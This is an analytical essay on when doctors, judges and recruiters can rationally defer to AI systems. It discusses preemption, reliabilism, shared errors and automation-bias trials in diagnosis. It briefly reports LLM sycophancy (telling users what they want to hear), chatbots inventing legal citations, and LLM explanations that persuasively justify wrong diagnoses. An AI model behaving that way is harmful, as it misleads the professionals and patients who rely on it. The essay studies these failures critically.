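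The functionalist answers that authority depends on what you want to learn. Jäger makes authority relative to a goal and notes that one source may be better for knowledge and another for understanding. A program could then be an authority on whether a scan shows pneumonia but not on how pneumonia damages the lung. Doctors also act on results they can't yet explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

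But causes matter even to someone who only wants accurate answers, because a correlation can disappear when conditions change. Suppose a hospital uses portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and a program learns that images from those scanners are more likely to show pneumonia. The program will do well there, but the clue is useless at a hospital where everyone gets a portable scan. A radiologist looks for signs that the disease itself causes, which are the same at both hospitals. The objection supports retesting a program at each hospital that adopts it, but it doesn't show that a less accurate doctor's judgment should always override a program that keeps passing those tests.

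### What kind of source is an AI output?

People learn from testimony by being told something, and from an instrument by reading a sign, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer. An LLM's answer has features of both. It consists of sentences, as testimony does, but on most views a speaker gives testimony only if she intends to communicate. Current AI systems probably have no intentions, so on those views their output is not testimony.

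Ori Freiman has proposed a third category, "AI-testimony". Bell reports Freiman's three conditions: the output states a proposition or allows one to be inferred, no human is directly involved in producing it, and it seems to the user like human testimony. Bell objects that the second condition excludes cases that ought to count. In Bell's example, a student gets essays from several LLMs and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor may learn something from the essay, but it doesn't meet the second condition because the student selected it. The same problem arises in court if a clerk asks an LLM for three draft orders and gives the judge the best one.

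More generally, Bell thinks that new labels are not enough. Even if everyone accepted the term "AI-testimony", a judge still wouldn't know when to believe it. He recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier when answering a particular question, as a scientist uses a model. The method has three conditions, adapted from the philosopher Mary Hesse: the human and the AI must share observable features; those features must be what gives the human the property in question, such as being worth deferring to; and no known difference between the two may break the connection between those features and that property.

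Bell illustrates this with an argument by Amber Ross, who starts from John Hardwig's minimum conditions for deferring to a human expert whose reasoning you can't follow: you haven't done the reasoning yourself, you couldn't do it, and you can't assess the evidence behind it. Ross turns these into conditions for deferring to an opaque AI system:

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale;
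- transparent models can't in practice do it;
- nobody can explain the system satisfactorily in the time available.

Bell points out that a cruder translation of the first condition, "nobody has done this task", would allow people to defer on something they could easily check. When a translation fails in this way, he recommends returning to the human case to look for the feature that the analogy missed. Even the corrected conditions are only minimal, and a program that guesses at random could meet all three.

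Bell thinks the method works best for questions about roles, such as how to choose between two AI systems when you know little about the subject. Goldman proposed judging human experts by their track records, their interests and biases, and whether other experts agree with them. Bell believes these tests carry over to AI because the differences between AI systems and people don't affect the tests. Bell seems too optimistic about agreement. Suppose two programs each give the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, they always agree and are right 90% of the time. Human experts can also share mistakes from the same textbook, but two chatbots with different names may run on the same underlying model, and a user has no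 easy way to find out.

### Who vouches for the answer

According to some philosophers, as Jäger describes their view, a radiologist who tells a colleague "this is pneumonia" both gives him evidence and invites him to take her word for it. On this view, her invitation relieves him of checking the claim and allows him to refer anyone who challenges it to her. The view is controversial as a theory of testimony, but it describes how hospitals and law firms divide their work. For example, a senior lawyer who relies on a colleague's research expects the colleague to defend it.

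Mizrahi's second argument against machine authority is that LLMs can't take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them. Sparrow et al. (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn that AI can lead to people being held responsible for claims they never asserted. For example, a clerk who pastes an LLM's paragraph into a memo may not realise that the judge will read it as the clerk's own claim.

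This seems right about testimony but too strong about evidence. If a doctor tests an anonymous program on 5,000 old scans with known diagnoses and it gets 96% of them right, its next answer is good evidence, even if its makers have vanished. The test is what supports her belief. If she also accepted responsibility by running it, that settles whom others can question about the belief.

The kind of source also affects what counts as a defeater, a piece of information that removes or weakens your reason to believe something.

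| Source | Who can stand behind it | Typical defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist says "pneumonia" | The radiologist | She was exhausted, she has a motive to mislead, or her colleagues disagree |
| A thermometer shows 39.5°C | Its maker and whoever calibrated it | A fault, bad placement, or a temperature outside its range |
| An LLM answers "pneumonia" | Nobody, until a person or firm agrees to | The case is unlike its training data, the question hinted at the answer, or the vendor has changed the model |

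A user who thinks of an LLM as a colleague may look for the wrong reasons to doubt its answers. She may reassure herself that it has no reason to lie when she should be asking whether her own wording suggested the answer. LLMs tend towards sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, so "This is pneumonia, isn't it?" is a worse question than "What does this show?" Someone who thinks of the LLM as a thermometer may instead assume that because it worked yesterday, it will work today on a different kind of question.

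Some defeaters, or reasons to reject a claim, require no knowledge of the subject. Jäger cites Thomas Grundmann's view that a layperson can reject a supposed authority's claim because other authorities disagree, because the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or because the claim conflicts with what is known in another field. A judge can use all of these against an LLM's draft. They help a recruiter less with a score of 0.43, which comes with no reasoning to examine and often no second opinion.

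When a doctor and an AI system disagree, according to TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, existing approaches try to settle the matter by deciding which of them has epistemic authority. Defeaters show why a general ranking isn't enough. A program may be better than a doctor across thousands of patients, but if she knows that this patient moved during the scan, she has a reason to doubt the program's answer that the ranking doesn't take into account. (How much weight such reasons should get against a superior source is the main issue between preemption and the total-evidence view.)

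### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they relied on his habits without trusting him to do anything for them. In separate 2020 papers, Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley applied the distinction to AI and concluded that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Ryan's reason was that AI systems have no emotions and cannot be held responsible. Hatherley worried that relying on AI could weaken trust between patients and doctors.

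Apologies illustrate the difference. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz observe in *Chatbot apologies* that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. A chatbot that has given a lawyer a fake case will readily produce the words of an apology, but it is echoing what people say in such situations, so the lawyer has no more reason to rely on its next citation.

Many philosophers think science needs more than reliance on accurate systems, for reasons Koskinen (2023) describes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they can't check, and according to a widely accepted view, this requires trust between people who can be held accountable. Many AI systems that scientists now use are inherently opaque, so there are parts of the work that no accountable person can follow. Doctors and judges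 depend on others' work in much the same way.

The usual reply is that people trust the developers, hospitals and regulators behind an AI system rather than the system itself. This is largely right, but it depends on what those people can promise. If nobody can follow how the system reached an answer, nobody can vouch for its reasoning. They can still vouch for its testing, as a drug company can vouch for trial results without knowing exactly how the drug works. A hospital might promise that it tested the program on its own patients, records the errors and will repeat the tests after every update. If it then skipped the tests, a patient could reasonably feel betrayed by the hospital, though the program itself can't betray him.

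Not everyone behind a system makes such promises. General-purpose chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information, so the professional who passes on an answer is the only person vouching for it. In hiring, a vendor can promise to test whether its scores differ between groups, but it can't honestly promise that the applicants its system rejects would have done badly in the job.

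## When is it rational to defer?

A doctor sees no pneumonia on a chest scan, but a program reports pneumonia, and the program is right more often than she is. Philosophers who accept that software can be an authority disagree about what she should do. On one view, called preemption, the program's answer should replace her own reasons, so what she saw on the scan no longer counts. On the total-evidence view, the program's answer is one strong reason, and she should weigh it with the others she has.

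### Preemption

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wanted to explain how laws and orders work. When two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator, the ruling has to replace their own arguments, because they will still have a dispute if each just adds the ruling to his own case and decides again. According to *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014), Raz thought an authority normally earns this treatment when people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

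Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she summarises her view that if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by adopting someone else's belief than by working it out yourself, that belief should replace your own reasons. She sees no conflict with thinking for yourself, because you still decide whom to follow.

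The main argument for preemption is about track records. Say a program is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor in 80. If she always follows the program, she will be right in 90. Each time she overrides it, she might correct an error, but she is more likely to introduce one. On this argument, even a compromise between the two opinions makes her less accurate than always following the program.

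Arnon Keren accepts preemption but doubts that Raz's theory can support it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he argues that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between political authority and authority over belief. One obvious difference is that a court order can bind people even when the judge got it wrong, because disputes have to end, whereas the only reason to believe a diagnosis is that it is likely to be right.

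Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption on different grounds. They rely on undercutting defeaters, which make a piece of evidence worthless instead of outweighing it. Suppose some widgets look red to you, and then you learn that a red light is shining on them. Your impression of red is no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's opinion undercuts a layperson's evidence in a similar way, because she learns from it that someone better qualified has already evaluated that evidence.

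In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes a pupil who learns that, according to Einstein, two events are not always either simultaneous or non-simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. If she weighs that experience alongside Einstein's opinion, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he is. But Einstein knew about everyday experience and was better at judging what it shows, so any departure from his conclusion is probably a mistake.

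Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the pupil has no reason to believe any of the following:

- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's opinion rests on something outside his field;
- the evidence allows more than one rational answer.

A program that reads scans has only the image, while the doctor may know that the patient has had a fever for three days. On Grundmann's account, the program's answer can preempt the doctor's own reading of the image, but not what she learned at the bedside. If a question of law is unsettled and competent lawyers can rationally disagree, an LLM's answer doesn't preempt the judge's reasons either. Patients also keep some authority. Grundmann says that a patient in terrible pain can reject a doctor's claim that she isn't in pain, because the patient knows about her pain in a way the doctor can't.

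A common objection is that preemption would require people to accept absurd answers. Suppose a program recommends ten times the dose that a nurse expects. If her own medical reasons no longer count, it seems she can't use them to reject the recommendation. Grundmann accepts this, and points out that true claims often seem absurd to people who know less. But the nurse can still look up the dose in a reference book or ask a pharmacist, because preemption doesn't rule out using other experts' opinions. Grundmann also accepts that weak evidence of someone's expertise only partly cancels a layperson's reasons. A nurse who knows the program only from the vendor's brochure can therefore rely more on her own judgement.

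Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption causes particular trouble when a person and an authority already agree. If the doctor had diagnosed pneumonia from the shadow on the lung before she opened the program, and the program then gave the same diagnosis, she would have to base her belief on the program's result alone and no longer on the shadow. If she later found out that the program was faulty, she would have given up a good reason for a bad one. Grundmann could fairly reply that she still remembers the shadow and can use it again once the program loses its authority. But this doesn't explain why she should be no more confident when the program's diagnosis matches her own than if she had only the program's.

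### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange coined the term "AI Preemptionism" for the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. He thinks this view is more appealing than the equivalent view about human authorities, because some AI systems are very accurate in narrow fields and don't get tired. He adds that they don't face social or economic pressures, which could reduce conflicts of interest, although the companies that build and buy them do. But he rejects the view and argues that three standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI.

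One danger is uncritical deference. No authority considers everything, but Lange expects users to assume that a system with excellent statistics has already taken their own reasons into account. A human expert's mistakes are easier to notice than a system's. Lange may overstate how infallible AI will seem, since Skitka's students followed an aid that they underrated, and Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after watching it make mistakes. But users don't have to think a system is infallible for the danger to arise. For example, a doctor might defer to a program because she wrongly assumes that it took a patient's fever into account.

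Another problem is entrenchment. A person raised in a community with bad authorities will find it hard to escape their influence if she has learned to set aside her own reasons. Lange thinks AI can make this worse by shaping what people see, and by showing no hesitation or accessible reasoning that would reveal a problem. This concern applies more to a social media feed than to a program that reads scans, and some systems do report how uncertain they are. It also applies to hiring, because a recruiter who always accepts a "do not recommend" label never meets the candidates who might have changed her mind about the software.

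Lange's remaining objection is that users lose their own basis for belief. A doctor who asks a colleague why he diagnosed pneumonia can usually reconstruct his reasoning. If she replaces her own reasoning with the output of an opaque program, she gets a conclusion without reasons she can understand. This matters less for the diagnosis than for later decisions, because if the antibiotics fail, she needs to know which parts of the diagnosis were uncertain. Doctors who stop reasoning through cases may also lose the skill, though how much they lose is an empirical question.

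In Lange's alternative, the user defers to a recognised authority by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

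Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but as a procedure it is close to Grundmann's limited preemption. Both would have the doctor follow a good program in ordinary cases and stop following it when she has information the program lacks. They differ mainly when none of the exceptions applies. Grundmann would then have her set aside her own reading of the scan, while Lange would have her keep it as a reason, although he gives no formula for how much it should count.

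Lange claims that his account gives a reason to keep humans in control even if nobody cares about accountability, because humans can notice when one of the four exceptions applies, but this reason holds only if they do notice. He also concedes that few current systems will easily meet his standard for an authority. Medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical testing come closest. An employer that has never tested whether a hiring score predicts good work has no grounds for deferring to it, so the four exceptions are irrelevant.

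Lange mentions Wolkenstein as one of the few other philosophers to apply this debate to AI. Wolkenstein recommends a "healthy mistrust" of opaque medical algorithms and hypothesizes, without survey evidence, that people distrust them because they fear having to let a machine's answer replace everything else they believe. If preemption is false, that fear is misplaced, though some caution remains sensible. A patient with no prior opinion can accept the result of a well-tested algorithm, but a patient whose other tests disagree with the algorithm should weigh the results against each other. Caution should increase with the stakes. Wolkenstein adds that either a person or a second algorithm could monitor whether the first one works.

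### What the two views recommend in practice

Suppose 1,000 patients might have pneumonia. Before anyone looks at their scans, each patient's chance of having it is 50%. A program is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, whether or not the patient is ill. Their errors are independent, so the program is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is wrong than when the doctor is right.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
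|---|---|---|
| Program right | 720 | 180 |
| Program wrong | 80 | 20 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 260 patients, and the program is right about 180 of them, or 69%. They agree about 740 and are right about 720 of those, or 97%. If the doctor knows only these averages, she should accept the program's answer whether or not she agrees with it, so preemption and the total-evidence view lead to the same diagnosis for every patient.

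But the two views give different levels of confidence. If the doctor replaces her own answer with the program's, she will be 90% confident every time. If she weighs both answers, she will be 97% confident when they agree and 69% confident when they don't. Suppose the hospital orders another test whenever a diagnosis is less than 80% likely to be right. She would never order one if she used only the program's answer, but if she weighed both, she would test the 260 patients on whom they disagree, and the program is wrong about 80 of them. When the answers differ, the program's can be the best available guess and still be a poor basis for treatment.

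A doctor can have good reason to override a diagnostic program when she knows more about a case than she usually does. Suppose she is 95% sure that a patient doesn't have pneumonia, and she is well calibrated, meaning that she is right in 95% of the cases where she feels this sure. The odds that she is right are 19 to 1, against 9 to 1 for a program that is right 90% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in her favour, so the program is right only 32% of the time. Under the same assumption, she should override the program whenever her well-calibrated confidence exceeds 90%.

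In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue more generally that the principle Grundmann and his colleagues defend is false, given reasonable assumptions about reliability. Grundmann could respond that a doctor who is justifiably 95% sure probably has evidence that the program lacks, and that his version already allows her to use it. She can use such evidence in treating the patient whether her case counts as an exception to preemption or a refutation of it.

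Weighing can also catch cases that Lange's list misses. Suppose two doctors, each right 80% of the time, independently disagree with the program. Neither is as reliable as the program, so it isn't clear that a "comparably reliable" authority disagrees. But when both doctors disagree with it, the program is right only 36% of the time.

Following the total-evidence view improves diagnoses only if people can tell when they know better than the program. Suppose the doctor feels sure about 400 of her 1,000 patients and unsure about the rest. She follows her own judgement for those 400 and the program for the other 600.

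| How often she is right | Correct if she always follows the program | Correct if she follows herself when sure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% when sure, 70% when unsure | 900 | 920 |
| 80% whether sure or unsure | 900 | 860 |

Both doctors in the table are right 80% of the time overall. The first gains 20 correct diagnoses by trusting her certainty. The second loses 40, because she is no more likely to be right when she feels certain, and she would do better to preempt. Someone who feels as sure as the first doctor can't tell by introspection which of the two she is. The professional forecasters in Logg's study were more like the second, because discounting an algorithm's advice made them less accurate.

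A hospital can check whether its doctors' confidence is justified by asking them to record a diagnosis and how sure they are of it before they see the program's answer, then comparing these records with later test results. If a doctor is right only 80% of the time when she says she is 95% sure, she should stop overriding the program on the basis of her confidence. An employer can't easily check its recruiters this way, because it doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

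### Shared errors

The 97% figure for agreement holds only if the doctor and the program make errors independently. In practice, they often err for the same reasons. The image may be blurred, or the patient may have a rare disease that resembles pneumonia. If developers trained the program on scans labelled by doctors, it may also have learned the doctors' mistakes.

The program is 90% accurate and the doctor 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same 2% of patients. The table shows what happens if that share rises while their accuracy stays the same.

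| Both wrong | Program right when they agree | Program right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 69% |
| 5% | 94% | 75% |
| 8.75% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% |

If the doctor and the program are wrong together in 5% of cases, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. The chance of error when they agree has roughly doubled, from under 3% to just over 6%, although neither has become less accurate overall. Disagreement is also stronger evidence that the program is right. In the last row the doctor is wrong whenever the program is, so every disagreement is her mistake.

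When both are wrong in 8.75% of cases, the program is right 90% of the time whether or not the doctor agrees, so her opinion adds nothing. This is what preemption would lead her to expect. Grundmann describes the same situation with Einstein and the pupil, where the authority has already made the best use of everything the other person knows. The two views therefore disagree partly about facts that a hospital can measure. It could check past cases in which doctors gave an opinion before seeing the program's, to see whether the program was right more often when the doctor agreed with it. If it was, the doctors' opinions contain information that the program's answers lack, and ignoring it would be a mistake.

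It also matters whether people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. A doctor who reads the program's diagnosis of pneumonia before looking at the scan may see pneumonia because she expects to. Her agreement is then weak evidence that the program is right. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to record hers before showing her the program's diagnosis.

### Averages that hide a weak spot

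So far the program in this example has been equally accurate for every patient, but real programs rarely are. Suppose developers test one on 10,000 scans, 9,000 from adults and 1,000 from children. It reads 93% of the adults' scans correctly and 63% of the children's. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and this may be the only accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure.

A doctor who is right 80% of the time with both groups should usually defer to this program about adults but not about children. When they disagree, the program is right 77% of the time about adults but only 30% of the time about children. If she applied the track-record argument to the overall figure, she would defer to the program about children too, even though she is more accurate with them.

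She can't always rely on the figure for patients like the one in front of her, because there may be more than one. This patient is a nine-year-old girl with asthma whose scan came from an old machine, and the program may have a different accuracy for children, for asthmatics and for scans from old machines. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the facts of the case don't determine which rate to use.

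Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If the test set included only 20 children with asthma and the program got 16 right, its true accuracy for such children could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. That range is too wide to show whether the program is better or worse than a doctor who is right 80% of the time. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group with enough cases for a useful estimate, and to check more carefully when the patient is unusual in a way the test set hardly covered.

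The same problem affects Lange's first exception, which applies when a question lies outside the system's validated area. That area could be described as "chest scans", "children's chest scans" or "scans from this machine", and the program may have passed its tests under only one of these descriptions. Grundmann's definition of expertise helps a little because it ties expertise to a method as well as a subject. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing with the naked eye that it has arrived. Similarly, a lawyer should ask which tasks a legal AI tool did well in testing. A high score for finding relevant cases is weak evidence that it can summarise them correctly.

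The pymetrics hiring models passed the usual discrimination test overall but failed it for about one position in ten. An applicant is assessed only by the model for the position she applies for, so the overall result is weak evidence of how that model treats people like her.

### Relying on an opaque system

If a doctor can't follow how a program reached its answer, she needs some other reason to believe it. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed one for computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They argued that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without understanding every step, provided they have good evidence that it is reliable.

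Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence, which carry over naturally to a program that reads scans:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program computes what its developers intended and that its answers match known diagnoses;
- robustness, for example whether the answer stays the same when someone slightly changes the brightness of the image;
- a history of successes and failures in earlier use;
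- expert knowledge, such as specialists' judgement about whether the developers chose suitable data and methods.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this account to medical AI in 2021. As Lange summarises their argument, trust in AI depends on whether its outputs are reliable and does not necessarily require transparency. The account explains why a doctor can reasonably use a well-tested program that nobody fully understands. It also gives her specific questions to ask, such as which of the old tests anyone has repeated after a vendor replaces the model, because the earlier track record belongs to a different program.

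However, computational reliabilism inherits the reference-class problem. If a program is reliable for adults but not for children, we can't call it reliable or unreliable without specifying which patients we mean. With a transparent system, a doctor might see that it relied on lung size, realise that this makes no sense for a child and reject the answer. With an opaque system, she can only hope that somebody tested it on enough children.

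The value of transparency depends on whether people can use it. Suppose an opaque program is right 90% of the time and a transparent one 87%. If a doctor who can follow the transparent program's reasoning corrects 4 of its 13 errors per 100 cases and spoils none of its correct answers, she reaches 91% and should prefer it. If she corrects only two, she reaches 89% and should prefer the opaque program. In some trials, explanations did not reliably help doctors tell good advice from bad, which suggests that she shouldn't assume she will correct four errors without testing it.

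Critics also distinguish being justified in believing something from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability alone doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do. Suppose a program recommends surgery for a patient because similar patients live longer on average after an operation. The prediction may be highly reliable, but the patient may prefer a shorter life without the side effects. If the doctor doesn't know that the program counted only survival, she can't tell him that the recommendation ignores the side effects he wants to avoid. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know what the developers set the program to achieve, though she doesn't need to follow every calculation.

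Establishing reliability also requires an independent way to check whether answers are right. Computational reliabilism is therefore more useful for diagnoses than for open questions of law or decisions to reject job applicants.

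## What happens to diagnosis when the AI is wrong?

A doctor who defers to a program that is right 90% of the time will act on a mistake in one case out of ten unless she notices it. Several experiments have measured how well doctors cope with such mistakes, usually by showing them advice the experimenters know is wrong. The results seem to conflict. In one trial, wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses much less accurate, but in another study it had almost no effect on accuracy.

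### Planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

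*Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025), the trial's registration, set out the scoring in advance. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

Physicians who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received unchanged advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, though its exact size is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians. Those who received the planted errors chose the right final diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

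These averages appear to cover all six vignettes, including the three with sound advice. If the errors made no difference to those three, the physicians chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That would be a large drop from 90.5%, but they would still have been right more often than not. Some may never have seen the errors, since the medical publication NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o.

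It would be easy to conclude that AI training doesn't protect doctors. But the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a nudge on 72 physicians who also had AI training.)

### Would any wrong advice do this?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have lowered the physicians' scores. If so, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to bad advice, but not that they are especially vulnerable when it comes from AI.

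A study could settle this by giving a third group identical recommendations, errors included, but attributing them to an experienced colleague. If this group did as badly as the physicians who knew the advice came from GPT-4o, the objection would be right. If it did better, the difference would be the harm caused by knowing that the advice came from an AI.

The trial also needed a fourth group with no advice, because nobody knows what these physicians would have scored alone. If they would have scored 85%, the planted errors did real damage, but if they would have scored 73%, the flawed set of recommendations left them no worse off overall than having no AI.

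An older experiment nearly includes the third group. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

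The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. In both cases where the advice was wrong, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI but followed it just as much, as Skitka's students did with their automated aid.

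*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI. The first experiment did not find this, possibly because participants saw some of the AI's mistakes and gave it less credit afterwards.

Gaube's results make the objection plausible but don't settle it for LLMs. Her participants read short advice from human experts under different labels, whereas an LLM can write several fluent paragraphs supporting a wrong answer. Doctors may find those paragraphs more persuasive than a brief note from a colleague, whatever the label.

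If doctors tend to follow any advice they see, teaching them about the weaknesses of LLMs will help less than requiring them to record their own diagnosis first. Even if AI advice is no more persuasive than a colleague's, doctors may see far more of it. Gaube and colleagues point out that a physician typically asks a colleague after reviewing the case herself, while software can offer an answer before she has started.

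### Lay people, physicians and skin disease

Physicians seemed to resist wrong advice in a much larger study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the study's preprint, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 marks was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They all saw a program's answer and its confidence level. The answer was right for ten images and wrong for two. Some participants saw nothing else, while others also got a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar images or a plain-language explanation. An LLM wrote these explanations to justify the answer the program had already given.

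With the program's help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanations did the most good when the program was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Participants found them persuasive even when dermatologists rated them poor. In one case, the program mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the LLM explained that the mole was asymmetrical. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a person without medical training had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

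Even so, the LLM explanations gave the best overall results, because the program was right five times out of six. On these figures, they would beat the bare answer if the program were right more than about 58% of the time, and beat having no AI if it were right more than 61% of the time. This assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate program, which they might not if they noticed its errors.

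Overall accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Since half the images were melanomas and the overall gain was 6 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. So the program did little to help people spot cancer, though it saved them a lot of needless worry.

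The physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, which could show any of 34 conditions. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With the program's help, this rose 21.5 points to about 33%. When the program was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and were resilient to the program's errors.

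Xu offers an explanation in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against it, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion.

This may be true, but even if the physicians had copied every wrong answer, their accuracy on those images could have fallen only from about 11.5% to zero. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the program's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it, but her accuracy doesn't change.

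Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians and relied on the program more, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison avoids the difference in difficulty between the two main tasks, but the students were also younger and may have differed from the physicians in other ways.

The physicians also resisted much of the program's good advice. The program was right about 79% of the time, so a physician who copied every answer would have been right more than twice as often as the physicians actually were. They did make some use of it, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis in their top three rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Many seem to have listed the program's answer below their own. What looks like skill at detecting errors may therefore partly be a general reluctance to put the program's answer first.

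### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu's team also varied when participants saw the program's answer. Half made a diagnosis and then saw the answer. The other half saw the answer first, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered with the answer hidden.

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by his department, Columbia University's DBMI, Xu says that people deferred more when they saw the recommendation first, even if they were physicians. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by about half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, but neither difference was statistically significant.

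The claim about deference depends on an unusual measure, which classed participants as deferential if all of their correct answers were on images where the program was also correct. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians who read LLM explanations, the share rose by 19 percentage points. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and format, with about 19 in each, so that rise represents about four people.

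The measure also fails to separate deference from lack of skill. If the program is wrong about two images, a physician who ignores it but gets both wrong anyway counts as deferential. This weakens another of the study's findings, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. The problem matters less for the comparison of orders, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to an order, so skill should have been similar in both groups.

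There is still a good case for asking doctors to diagnose first, since it takes little effort in a setting like this and may reduce deference. But the study does not show that it makes final diagnoses more accurate.

### How the two studies fit together

Qazi's trial and Xu's study conflict less than they seem to, because they measure harm differently. Qazi compared physicians who got wrong advice with physicians who got correct advice, while Xu compared the diagnoses physicians made after getting wrong advice to those the same physicians made unaided.

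Suppose a doctor is right 60% of the time alone, 85% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. By Qazi's method, which compares wrong advice with right advice, wrong advice lowers her accuracy by 25 points. By Xu's, which compares it with no advice, her accuracy doesn't change. Xu's physicians followed a similar pattern. Right advice raised their accuracy by more than 21 points and wrong advice left it roughly unchanged, so the gap between right and wrong advice was larger than the 14 points Qazi reported.

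The studies also differ in ways that could make wrong advice more harmful in Qazi's trial. Qazi's physicians could score 85%, so their scores had further to fall than those of Xu's physicians, who started at 11.5%. Half of Xu's physicians also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the program's.

The studies also used different kinds of errors. Xu used real mistakes by a program, and found that people tended to outperform it on images with atypical symptoms or distracting features. A doctor may notice that such an image is unusual and be more careful. Qazi's researchers chose which errors to plant, and the patients involved may not have seemed unusual.

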